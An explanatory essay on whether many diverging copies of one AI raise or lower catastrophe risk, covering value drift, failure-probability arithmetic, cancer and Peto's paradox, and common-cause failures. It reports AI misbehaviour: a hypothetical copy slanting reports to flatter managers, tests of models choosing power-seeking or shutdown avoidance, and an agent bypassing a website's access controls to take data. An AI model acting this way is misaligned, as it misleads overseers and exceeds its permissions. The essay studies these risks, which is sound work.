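# Many diverging copies of one AI: does variety in their values raise or lower the risk?

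## How copies of one AI can come to hold different values

An AI system is a file of numbers plus the code that runs it, and anyone who has both can start as many copies as their computers can run. AI companies already do this, and the assistants that answer two different customers are usually copies of the same program. Copies stay alike if they never change, but those that keep learning from what happens to them can grow apart. Their values may change too, meaning what they try to bring about and what they refuse to do along the way.

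Whether this divergence makes a large population of AIs more or less dangerous is an open question in AI safety. If a thousand AIs each develop in their own way, there are more chances for one to go wrong, but they may be less likely to go wrong together. Both possibilities matter most for a kind of AI that nobody has built, so we begin with how it would work.

### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes a version he calls brain-like AGI. He supposes that certain algorithmic tricks in the brain let people, and societies of people, invent a science from nothing and carry a big project through over years, and that future AIs will do the same things by the same tricks. Such an AI would not be a scan of somebody's brain, and it need not have human goals. All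 this is a forecast, and his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* puts superintelligent brain-like AGI 5 to 25 years off, though he adds that it could come sooner or later than that.

The design has two parts. One learns from scratch, starting with nothing useful in it and filling up through experience. Byrnes assigns this role mainly to the cortex in the human brain. The other part holds the innate drives, which make pain count as bad and eating when hungry count as good. In people, these drives centre on the hypothalamus and brainstem. In an AI, programmers would write them as a reward function, which is code that gives a number for how good the current situation is. Byrnes holds that every human desire, including compassion and the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from such signals. One of his reasons is that MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess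 and Go, would make random moves forever if its reward were permanently set to zero.

When the system thinks of a plan, a learned component called the value function scores it by how much reward it is likely to bring. If the score is high, the system acts, the drives respond to the result with actual reward, and that reward corrects the value function. Meanwhile, another learned component, the world-model, gets better at predicting what follows from what. The values of a brain-like AGI, in the everyday sense, are therefore mostly in the value function. The programmers write the drives but not the values, which form over the system's working life under the influence of the drives and whatever the system happens to encounter.

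Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about whether the brain divides up this way. Byrnes counts Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins as probable supporters of the idea. Most evolutionary psychologists, along with Steven Pinker, would reject it because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If the critics are right, an AI designed like the brain would presumably have more built-in content, and its copies would share more that experience could not change.

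### Learning without an end date

Large language models, the AI systems in general use today, learn during training, when developers adjust their weights, the billions of numbers that determine their behaviour. The developers stop adjusting the weights before releasing the model. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after release. When it met a fact that contradicted its beliefs, it would revise its world-model and build on the revision from then on, using the same process in a customer's office as in the laboratory.

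Switching off the learning would defeat the purpose. Byrnes thinks the power of such a system comes from generating ideas, keeping the ones that work and building on them, with no fixed limit. Such a system constantly changes its weights. Even if it has good intentions when somebody examines it, he writes, “it becomes a different AGI as you run it”.

Suppose a company spends heavily to raise one brain-like AGI to competence, then saves a snapshot of its state. Raising a second AGI from scratch could cost about as much, whereas another copy of the first costs only the computers to run it. The company therefore starts 1,000 copies from the snapshot and places each in a different firm, including a freight broker, a hospital supplier and a video game maker. The copies are identical on the first morning, but each has several years of learning on the job ahead of it.

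Drift is the change in a copy's values, through its own learning, after it starts from the snapshot. All 1,000 copies have the same drives, but they drift apart because the drives respond to circumstances, which differ between firms. For example, one built-in drive might give reward when the people around the copy approve of what it does. At the freight broker, managers thank the copy for reporting late shipments early. At the hospital supplier, managers respond coldly to bad news and warmly to good news. After a year, without either copy malfunctioning, the first copy's value function rates candour highly and the second's rates pleasant reports highly.

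The copies' shared drives also sometimes pull their values back together. When a copy tries a course of action it has overrated, it will often get less reward than it expected and lower its rating. Byrnes considers this correction important. He thinks a value function's mistakes about unfamiliar plans matter only when an action cannot be undone or when the agent deliberately avoids something, as a person avoids an addictive drug. But either situation could keep the copies' values different. For example, the copy at the hospital supplier has learned to avoid bad news, so it has few chances to discover that people sometimes thank it for being candid.

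The company that made the snapshot would have trouble tracking these changes from outside. Byrnes describes an AI that has spent six months working out a start-up's strategy. A supervisor who hasn't done that work cannot judge one decision on its own, because it rests on everything the AI has learned about the business. The original snapshot would have the same problem if it were brought back to check on its copies. Byrnes also objects to relying on inspection of an AI's weights for safety. The AI keeps learning, so the findings go out of date, and a firm that keeps pausing its AI to repeat the inspection may lose business to a firm that does not. With 1,000 copies, the company would have 1,000 sets of weights to inspect, each changing in a different way.

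### Drift, spread and danger

"The copies have diverged" can mean several things, and a rough numerical example helps distinguish them. Suppose we could score each copy from 0 to 100 for how much weight it gives to harm suffered by people outside its firm. Suppose the snapshot scores 80, and any copy scoring below 50 is a dangerous copy, meaning that its values would lead it to do very great harm if it had the chance.

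After three years, each of the 1,000 copies has a score. The average drift is the mean of those scores minus 80, so a mean of 70 is an average drift of ten points for the worse, and a mean above 80 is a drift for the better. Spread is how much the copies' values differ from one another at that time. A convenient measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a copy's score from the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average drift and the standard deviation determine how many dangerous copies to expect.

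| Mean score after three years | Spread (standard deviation) | Expected dangerous copies in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | practically none |
| 80 | 10 | about 1 |
| 70 | 10 | about 23 |
| 60 | 0 | none |
| 45 | 0 | all 1,000 |
| 45 | 10 | about 691 |

If all the copies drift together, their average can fall from 80 to 60 without any copy becoming dangerous. If the average stays at 80 but the copies have a spread of 10, about one crosses the line, and if the average also falls by ten points, about 23 do. Once the average has fallen to 45, spread reduces the number of dangerous copies instead of increasing it. Identical copies would all be dangerous at that point, while a spread of 10 leaves about 309 of them safe.

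The figures are invented, and the model is crude. Real values would not fit on one scale, and they might not follow a bell curve. The estimate for the case with one dangerous copy depends heavily on the curve's far tail, where a small error in shape can change the answer severalfold.

Differences in knowledge and style do not count toward the score. The copy at the freight broker will know customs codes and write tersely, while the copy at the games company will know other things and may joke. If the two would still make the same choices when given the same facts and options, their values have no spread, however different they seem to the people who work with them. Two copies with different values might also behave identically for years because their jobs have not yet involved a choice on which those values differ.

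In a brain-like AGI, knowledge and values would be hard to keep separate for long. New knowledge lets the AGI consider new kinds of plans, which its value function then has to score for the first time. A copy that has not learned how a cartel works has no inclination for or against joining one. After three years working in freight, it may well have one, while a copy that spent those years elsewhere may not.

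In most cases one can imagine, drift for the worse also wouldn't make a copy dangerous. The copy that slants its reports to please its managers may hurt its firm, but that falls well short of very great harm. A copy counts as dangerous because of what it would do if it had the chance, so a dangerous copy may schedule lorries for years without harming anyone.

### Copies that share fixed weights

Today, by contrast, copies of an AI model usually run on the same fixed weights. Willison (2024) reproduces an April 2024 statement in which Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, explained why Claude had not changed since its launch. Clinton said that every server loads the same model file, which cannot change once loaded, and that the company had not altered the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. “We don’t see anywhere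 where drift could happen,” Clinton wrote. Two copies of such a model can still answer the same question differently because word choice involves chance, but these differences do not build up in the model, since every new conversation starts from the same weights.

The context, the text that a copy has in front of it while it works, varies from copy to copy. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes copies with separate contexts and no shared memory, many of which exist only briefly, to do one subtask without knowing how it fits into the larger job. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, also note that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as many instances at once. They write that so many people use Claude that its decisions are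 “more like policies than individual choices”, so it should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the response that is best across all of them. They also warn that errors can compound or repeat across conversations.

If the 1,000 firms had copies of a model like this, each copy might keep notes on its firm and reread them at the start of every task. After three years the notes would differ a great deal, and the copies might behave differently too, since a model acts on what is in its context. But if the firms deleted the notes, the copies would be interchangeable again, because their weights would not have changed. Since the copies share the same weights, a flaw in those weights would be present at all 1,000 firms from the start and could make many copies fail together.

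Nobody could reset a brain-like AGI so easily. A copy's knowledge of the freight business and the values it has developed are both stored in weights that have been changing for three years. The firm could go back to the snapshot, but it would lose everything the copy had learned about the job, which is what made it worth more than a fresh copy.

### The two arguments

This picture can lead to two opposite conclusions. According to the weakest-link argument, running more diverging copies raises the risk of a catastrophe, because each copy has some chance of becoming dangerous and one dangerous copy is enough to cause one.

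According to the diversity argument, if copies of an AI have different values, whatever turns one copy dangerous is less likely to turn most or all of them dangerous at the same time. Some safe copies should then remain, and they can limit the damage the others do.

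## The argument that more copies mean more risk

The weakest-link argument has four premises:

1. Each copy has some chance, p, of becoming dangerous over a given period.
2. The copies' chances are largely independent, so one copy turning dangerous makes it no likelier that another will.
3. The value of p does not fall as the number of copies grows.
4. One dangerous copy is enough for catastrophe.

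If all four hold, adding copies pushes the chance of catastrophe towards certainty, however small p is.

Few people would claim that p is exactly zero, because that would mean ruling out every bad lesson a copy might learn in years of work. The other two assumptions, that copies fail independently and that one failure is enough to cause serious harm, are more open to doubt. A flaw in the snapshot would make the copies' failures correlated, and how much harm one copy can do depends on what is there to stop it. Both assumptions need their own sections. If we grant them for now, we still have to do the arithmetic and ask whether p stays constant.

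### From one copy to thousands

A copy stays safe with probability 1 − p. If the chances are independent, two copies both stay safe with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n copies all stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one becomes dangerous is whatever is left over:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming dangerous during its working life. With 100 copies, the chance of at least one dangerous copy is 9.5%. With 1,000 copies it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is 99.3%.

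Multiplying n by p gives the average number of dangerous copies, not the probability that there is at least one. For 1,000 copies the average is exactly 1, but about 37% of such populations would contain no dangerous copies and about 26% would contain two or more. When the product is small, it is close to the probability and can replace the formula as a shortcut. For 100 copies it gives 10%, compared with the true 9.5%.

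Real copies would not all have the same p, since some jobs are more corrupting than others. The formula then multiplies together each copy's chance of staying safe, and a few high-risk copies can account for most of the total risk. If 999 copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of turning dangerous and one copy has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one turns dangerous is about 10.1%, nearly all of it from the one copy.

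A developer might also work backwards from an acceptable total risk. If the chance of at least one dangerous copy among 10,000 is to stay below 1%, p has to be about one in a million. Trials alone could hardly establish this, because the developer would have to watch about three million copies through their whole working lives without seeing a failure to be 95% confident that p was so low.

### What the passing years do to p

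For copies that drift, p depends heavily on how long they run. On the 0-to-100 score from the previous section, the snapshot is at 80 and the danger line is at 50. Suppose each copy's score moves in many small independent steps, up as often as down, and that after one year the scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. The danger line is 30 points below the snapshot, which is five times that standard deviation.

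This kind of movement is a random walk. Because the steps partly cancel, the spread grows with the square root of time, so it is 6 points after one year and 12 after four. Biologists use the same model for species that descend from a common ancestor. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes it as change with an average of zero and a variance equal to a rate multiplied by the time elapsed.

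The chance that a copy has crossed the line at some point is twice the chance that it finishes the period beyond it. This is because a copy that reaches the line is then as likely to move up as down, so for every copy that finishes beyond the line, on average one other reached it and came back. After one year, the line is five standard deviations away, so the chance of finishing beyond it is about 3 in 10 million and the chance of having crossed it is about 6 in 10 million. After four years, the line is only two and a half standard deviations away, and the chance of having crossed it is 1.2%.

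| Years since the snapshot | Chance that a given copy has crossed | At least one of 1,000 has crossed | The same, with values pulled back towards the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00006% | 0.06% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 33% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1.2% | over 99.99% | 0.4% |

A population of 1,000 copies goes from almost no risk to near certainty in three years, and nobody has added a copy. In this model, age matters more than numbers. Running 1,000 copies for one year and 250 copies for four years gives the same amount of work, but the first plan carries a 0.06% risk and the second about 96%. (Restarting old copies from the snapshot would set the clock back, at a price that a later section weighs.)

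The result also depends heavily on the yearly standard deviation, which nobody knows. If it were 7.5 points instead of 6, the line would be four standard deviations away, and the one-year risk for 1,000 copies would be 6% instead of 0.06%. If values sometimes moved in large jumps, the small-step model would understate the early risk, perhaps by a lot.

The last column of the table adds a pull back towards the start. Brain-like AGI might have such a pull, because disappointing rewards correct overrated plans. The usual mathematical model is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which every deviation fades at a steady rate while new random steps continue. Comparative biologists also use this model, and *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as an alternative to the plain random walk for modelling how species diverge.

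In the table, half of any deviation fades in about 17 months. The spread then levels off at 6 points, so the line stays five standard deviations away however long the copies run. Each year still brings a small chance that a copy will drift far enough to cross the line, so the risk grows slowly, reaching about 6% for 1,000 copies after twenty years.

A weak pull would be much less reassuring. If a deviation took seven years to fade by half, the spread would eventually reach about 13 points, and about 13 of the 1,000 copies would then be past the line at any time. Even a strong pull would not affect a copy that avoids correction, as the one at the hospital supplier does. This also assumes that the pull is back towards 80. If the built-in drives pulled every copy towards a score of 40, a stronger pull would only make them reach it sooner.

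### Rare behaviour in large numbers of runs

No brain-like AGI exists to study, but in language models we can see how rare behaviour turns up as the number of tries grows. The best evidence on forecasting it comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A safety test may cover a thousand queries while a released model answers billions, so its developer faces much the same problem as the developer who cannot watch three million copies.

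They estimate the probability that a given query produces a bad answer, rather than checking whether a single answer was bad. If the model refuses a query 99 times in 100, a single check will usually find no problem, even though the query has a 1% chance of failure. They calculate the risk for a whole deployment with the product formula above, using queries in place of copies and a separate p for each query.

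The forecast relies on the ten riskiest queries in the test set. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such risky queries are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives reason to expect the points to fall roughly on a straight line. They then extend the line to predict how risky the worst queries would be in a much larger set.

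They tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That is good for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error can greatly change the result of the weakest-link formula. With 100 copies, raising each copy's chance of being dangerous from 0.1% to 1% raises the chance of at least one dangerous copy from 9.5% to 63%.

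In another experiment, closer to the case of one AI working at many firms, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a single model different jobs and personalities. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 on questions where no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. So instructions alone can change how likely a fixed model is to pick such an answer, and the extreme cases are at least partly predictable. However, multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model would do with real tools.

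In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, first taking one answer to each request and then repeating it unchanged to collect 10,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, it rose from 0.3% to 18%.

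Part of that rise could be measurement error. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Those mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts by the same formula as real failures. If the judge wrongly condemned one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of safe requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer after 10,000 attempts each. The large differences between models suggest that judging errors don't explain all of the rise, but the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

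Their work on rewording is perhaps more relevant to drifting copies. Another AI paraphrased each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion. For one paraphrase, it was 1.5 in a thousand. Reaching even odds of a harmful answer would take about 140 billion tries with the original wording and about 460 with the paraphrase. If such a small change in wording can change p that much, a value of p measured in one office may be a poor estimate of p in another.

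Failures have also occurred outside the laboratory. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a scheme for publishing cases in which its models had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 by mid-October. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, after repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Nobody can estimate p from the 19 cases without knowing how many runs they were drawn from. The cases may also not be independent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that training had rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating.

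All this evidence concerns many queries to a model, or many runs of one, not copies that learn and drift. It makes the formula more believable as a description of rare events at scale, but it doesn't show how fast p grows as a copy ages, which matters most in the random-walk model. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries after release resemble the ones in the test, whereas a copy in its third year may differ from anything its developer tested.

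An informal version of the argument does let a failure persist. The forum post *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale* imagines a model that runs in a loop, taking its own output as input. It assumes, with invented numbers, that one output in 100,000 is bad and that one bad output in 100,000 starts a chain in which each bad output makes the next one bad. At 10 billion runs a day, that means roughly one self-sustaining failure a day, until one of them starts more loops like itself. A commenter called the result "AGI cancer" and expected it to use up its owner's computing budget and stop.

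### Cancer as a test of whether p stays put

Cancer is a useful comparison because biologists have data on it for hundreds of species. A body's many cells all descend from one, and any of them may turn malignant. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, calculates the risk of cancer with the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of cells. If each cell had a one-in-a-million chance of turning malignant, an animal with 10,000 cells would have a 1% risk of cancer, and nearly every animal with about three million cells would get it.

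Time affects cancer risk much as it affects the random walk. Most adult cancers need five or six mutations, which is one reason the risk climbs steeply with age. *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) gives an approximate rule in which doubling an animal's size doubles its expected risk, while doubling its lifespan multiplies the risk by 64.

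On these assumptions, large animals should get far more cancer than small ones. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer. This is Peto's paradox. As late as 2017, *Peto's Paradox*, by Tollis, Boddy and Maley, still stated that gigantic animals do not get more cancer than humans. If that is right, the risk per cell must be far lower in a large body, and the assumption that p does not fall as n grows is false for cells.

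Newer data complicate this. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Zachary Compton and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species. An earlier version reports that both benign and malignant tumours are more common in heavier species. According to Lynch, however, the study found a link with body mass using only one of two statistical methods, and only in mammals. In February 2025, Butler and colleagues analysed 263 species of amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles, found more cancer in the larger species of all four groups, and declared the paradox false.

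Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed* that Butler's group had misread the paradox. Peto predicted that risk should grow in proportion to the number of cells, and a modest rise falls far short of that. Simons makes the same objection with figures. In the Butler group's data, cancer rises from about 2.5% to about 7% as body mass grows roughly 3,000-fold. If the risk per cell, p, had stayed the same, nearly all the heaviest animals would have cancer. For the formula to give 7%, p has to fall about a thousandfold over that range.

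The critics seem right about this, and it is the version of the question that matters for AI copies. Larger animals probably get somewhat more cancer, but far less than expected from their cell numbers. Lynch reaches much the same conclusion, calling the paradox false in a strict sense but still valid in a looser one. Even the modest rise is uncertain. When Dujon and colleagues reanalysed several of the data sets, heavier mammals had a higher risk of malignant tumours but a lower risk of dying from cancer, with wide uncertainty around both results. Many species have so few post-mortems that a true cancer rate of 10% is hard to tell from zero.

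Large animals have extra defences against cancer. Elephants, for example, have about 20 copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. Butler and colleagues found that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly have less cancer than others of the same size, which they take as a sign that better defences evolved along with bigger bodies. Compton and colleagues doubt this interpretation because the measure of size change also counts lineages that shrank quickly, and because defences might lag behind a rapid change in size. But both groups accept that defences evolved.

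Dogs show what can happen when body size increases faster than defences against cancer evolve. Breeders created most European breeds within the last 200 years, and some of the very large ones reached their present size only recently. In *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, da Silva (2026) found that among modern breeds the share of deaths due to cancer rises from 17% at 10 kilograms to 29% at 50. The formula predicts a rise to 61% for five times as many cells with the same p, although big dogs also die younger and so have less time to develop tumours. In ancient breeds the share appeared to fall with size, which fits the idea that defences need time to catch up with growth. But only three ancient breeds had cancer data, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

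The dogs are probably a better guide than the elephants for AI copies. A developer can go from 1,000 copies to 10,000 in an afternoon, using the same snapshot and the same safeguards, and copying alone does not lower p. In fact, p might rise if the same number of supervisors has to watch ten times as many copies. But a developer, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, and a bigger business may pay for better checks.

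Those checks would have to improve quickly. To keep the total risk constant while the population grows tenfold, p, the chance that any one copy is dangerous, must fall about tenfold. If p fell only from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,200 (a factor of the square root of ten), going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 would still raise the chance of at least one dangerous copy from 63% to 96%. Elephants inherited their defences from ancestors that survived while others died of cancer, but a developer can learn this way only from failures that are not catastrophic.

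## What happens to the risk when copies fail together

The 63% chance of at least one dangerous copy among 1,000 rests on the assumption that copies fail independently. Engineers who design backup systems have learned to distrust that assumption. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes a DC-10 airliner with three hydraulic lines, two of them backups. All three ran through the same part of the fuselage, so an accident that destroyed that part left the aircraft with no hydraulics.

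In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe common cause failures as several failures that come from one shared cause, and warn that such failures can undo the benefit of having spares. Copies of one AI start from the same snapshot and have the same built-in drives, which are obvious candidates for a shared cause.

The textbook *Risk Assessment* distinguishes positive dependence, where one failure makes another more likely, from negative dependence, where one failure makes another less likely. Negative dependence might arise if a scandal at the freight broker led the other 999 firms to watch their copies more closely. For copies of a single snapshot, positive dependence is the main worry.

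### A hidden factor behind every copy

Copies can be dependent without any contact with one another. In a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. Somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if they were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. Instead, both land tails 26% of the time, the average of 16% and 36%. If the first coin lands tails, the 60% condition is more likely to be the one picked, so the second coin's chance of tails rises from 50% to 52%.

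The same idea works for AI copies. Let P be the chance that any given copy becomes dangerous once some hidden factor has taken its value. P may be high or low, and nobody knows which in advance, but its average is p, the chance of failure from the previous section. Given P, the copies fail independently. For n copies,

chance of at least one dangerous copy = 1 − E[(1 − P)^n]

chance that all n are dangerous = E[P^n]

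where E means the average over the possible values of P, weighted by how likely each one is. If P can take only one value, these are the ordinary formulas for independent copies.

For drifting copies, the hidden factor could be the average score that their built-in drives lead to, which nobody knows at the start. In the earlier example with a spread of 10 points, a fall in the average from 80 to 45 raised each copy's chance of being dangerous from about 0.1% to 69%. So even if each copy departs from the average independently, the copies' failures are dependent, because a lower average makes every copy more likely to be dangerous.

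With two copies, the chance that both become dangerous is E[P²], which equals p² plus the variance of P. The chance that at least one does is 2p − p² minus that variance. For a given p, a higher variance therefore makes a double failure more likely and reduces the chance of any failure by the same amount. Eckhardt and Lee use the variance to measure how far a system departs from independence. They also point out that rare failures need not be independent, since P can be low on average and still vary a great deal.

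The result is similar with 1,000 copies. If P is certain to be 0.1%, the chance that no copy becomes dangerous is 37%. If P is instead equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.15%, the lower value raises that chance by 24 percentage points, to 61%, while the higher value lowers it by only 14 points, to 22%. The chance of at least one dangerous copy therefore falls from 63% to about 59%, although the average risk per copy has not changed. If P is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, the chance of at least one dangerous copy falls to 43%.

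This happens because (1 − P)^n, plotted against P, drops steeply at first and then flattens out, while P^n stays close to zero for most values of P and then rises steeply as P approaches 1. Both curves are convex, meaning they bend upward, and the average of a convex function is never lower than the function's value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Spreading out the possible values of P around a fixed average therefore raises both the chance that no copy fails and the chance that every copy does.

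The expected number of dangerous copies is n × p whether or not the copies fail independently. If dependence concentrates the same expected number of failures in fewer possible futures, more futures will have no failures.

### A thousand copies, four kinds of dependence

Suppose again that a company runs 1,000 copies, each with an average 0.1% chance of becoming dangerous. At one extreme, the copies are independent. At the other, either all of them become dangerous or none do, so P is 1 with probability 0.1% and 0 otherwise.

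An intermediate case splits the average risk evenly between a common cause and separate failures. The common cause has a 0.05% chance of making every copy dangerous. Otherwise, each copy has about a 0.05% chance of going wrong independently. Reliability engineers call this kind of split a beta-factor model. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, part of a software manual, describes it as the most basic model of common cause failures, because it assumes that the common cause always makes every component fail.

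A common cause could also be milder. The last row of the table assumes a 10% chance that the snapshot has a flaw. The flaw gives each copy a 1% chance of becoming dangerous, and no copy becomes dangerous without it.

| Kind of dependence | At least 1 dangerous | At least 5 | At least 6 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 63% | 0.36% | 0.06% | practically never |
| Half the risk from a common cause | 39% | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
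| Fully shared fate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mild flaw in the snapshot | 10% | 9.7% | 9.3% | practically never |

In every row, the expected number of dangerous copies is one. With independent copies, the company will probably have none, one or two. With fully shared fate, it will almost certainly have none, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will have 1,000.

The rows also differ in what the company should conclude when it finds its first dangerous copy. If the copies are independent, the chance that any given other copy is dangerous is still 0.1%. With the mild flaw it is 1%, and if half the risk comes from a common cause it is 50%. With fully shared fate, the company can be sure that all the others are dangerous too. So the right response to one bad copy might be to restart that copy or to shut down all 1,000, depending on how strongly the copies' failures are correlated,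 which the company may never have estimated.

### The harm curve

Which of these rows is safest depends on how much harm we expect from one dangerous copy, from two, and so on up to 1,000. The harm curve plots these amounts against the number of dangerous copies. To get the expected harm for the whole population, we multiply each amount by the probability of having that many dangerous copies and add up the results.

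If one dangerous copy is enough for catastrophe, as in the weakest-link argument, the curve reaches its full height at one dangerous copy and stays flat after that. In that case, only the first column of the table matters. Independent copies are about 630 times as risky as copies that are either all dangerous or all safe, so the developer should want the copies to be as alike as possible.

If harm is proportional to the number of dangerous copies, dependence does not change the expected harm. When each dangerous copy does a billion dollars of damage, the expected damage is a billion dollars in all four rows. A government or an insurer might still prefer frequent small losses to a rare enormous one, but in that case the harm, as they value it, is not really proportional to the number of dangerous copies.

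If catastrophe requires many dangerous copies, shared fate is worse than independence. Suppose 500 dangerous copies must act at once to overwhelm the safe ones. Independent copies will practically never include that many dangerous ones, while copies with a shared fate will with probability 0.1%. In this example, shared fate would still be worse if catastrophe required only six dangerous copies, but not if it required five. Independent copies have about a 0.06% chance of including at least six dangerous ones and a 0.36% chance of including at least five, compared with 0.1% for shared fate in both cases.

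The two intermediate rows complicate this. If it takes six dangerous copies to cause a catastrophe, the population with half its risk from a common cause is slightly safer than either extreme. The common cause occurs half as often as it does under fully shared fate, and individual failures are too rare to add up to six. At the same threshold, the mild flaw is far worse than any of the other cases. When present, it produces about ten dangerous copies on average, so it remains worse than fully shared fate until a catastrophe requires more than about 18. A flaw that makes every copy somewhat less trustworthy can therefore be a greater threat than one that makes every copy dangerous, if it is also more likely to exist.

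Spreading out the values of P around the same average raises expected harm if each further dangerous copy adds more harm than the one before, and lowers it if each adds less. For example, if harm grows with the square of the number of dangerous copies, so that two working together do four times the harm of one, expected harm is about 2 units for independent copies and 1,000 units under fully shared fate. Neither case covers a curve that stays flat up to some threshold and then jumps, because the harm added by each further copy rises at the threshold and then falls. This is why the order in the table changes from column to column.

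Bank regulators face a version of this problem. A bank that diversifies is less likely to fail, but if all banks diversify by buying the same mixture of assets, a fall in the value of that mixture hits every one of them. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* examines the conflict between the assets that individual banks want to hold and the pattern of holdings that best protects the system, if a regulator gives extra weight to avoiding several failures at once. Such a regulator might accept somewhat riskier banks in return for less similar ones.

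Supporters of the weakest-link argument and of the diversity argument can therefore agree on the probability theory and still reach opposite conclusions. They disagree mainly about the harm curve and how much the copies' failures would depend on one another. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a similar divide, between the older view that one rogue superintelligence means defeat and more recent talk of "coordinated failures", in which every copy goes rogue at once. A later section discusses which harm curve is realistic.

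All these comparisons hold p fixed, but real choices may change it. Letting copies learn in separate firms could make their failures less dependent on each other but also make each copy more likely to fail. If so, even someone who thinks a catastrophe would take many dangerous copies would have to weigh the two effects against each other.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known experiment on dependent failure tested computer programs. In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will seldom be wrong. Makers of aircraft and railway signals were already using forms of the method when *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson,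 1986) tested that assumption statistically.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students write a program for a simple anti-missile system, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same written requirements but were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of tests so that the screening would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

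Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that independent programs would have done so on 127, about a tenth as many. The gap is much wider for larger groups. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one case in the million. They did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

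Being taught at the same university does not explain the common faults, because all those that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities. Inexperience does not explain them well either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be either zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Other students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when arithmetic has limited precision.

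These mistakes suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for nearly everybody, as the hidden-factor model describes. Eckhardt and Lee developed the model for software, with P as the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on a given input. Programs fail independently only if P is the same for practically every input, meaning that those inputs are equally hard.

Avizienis, of UCLA, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate and the program too small, and that UCLA's own, more rigorous experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, almost five years after first presenting their results.

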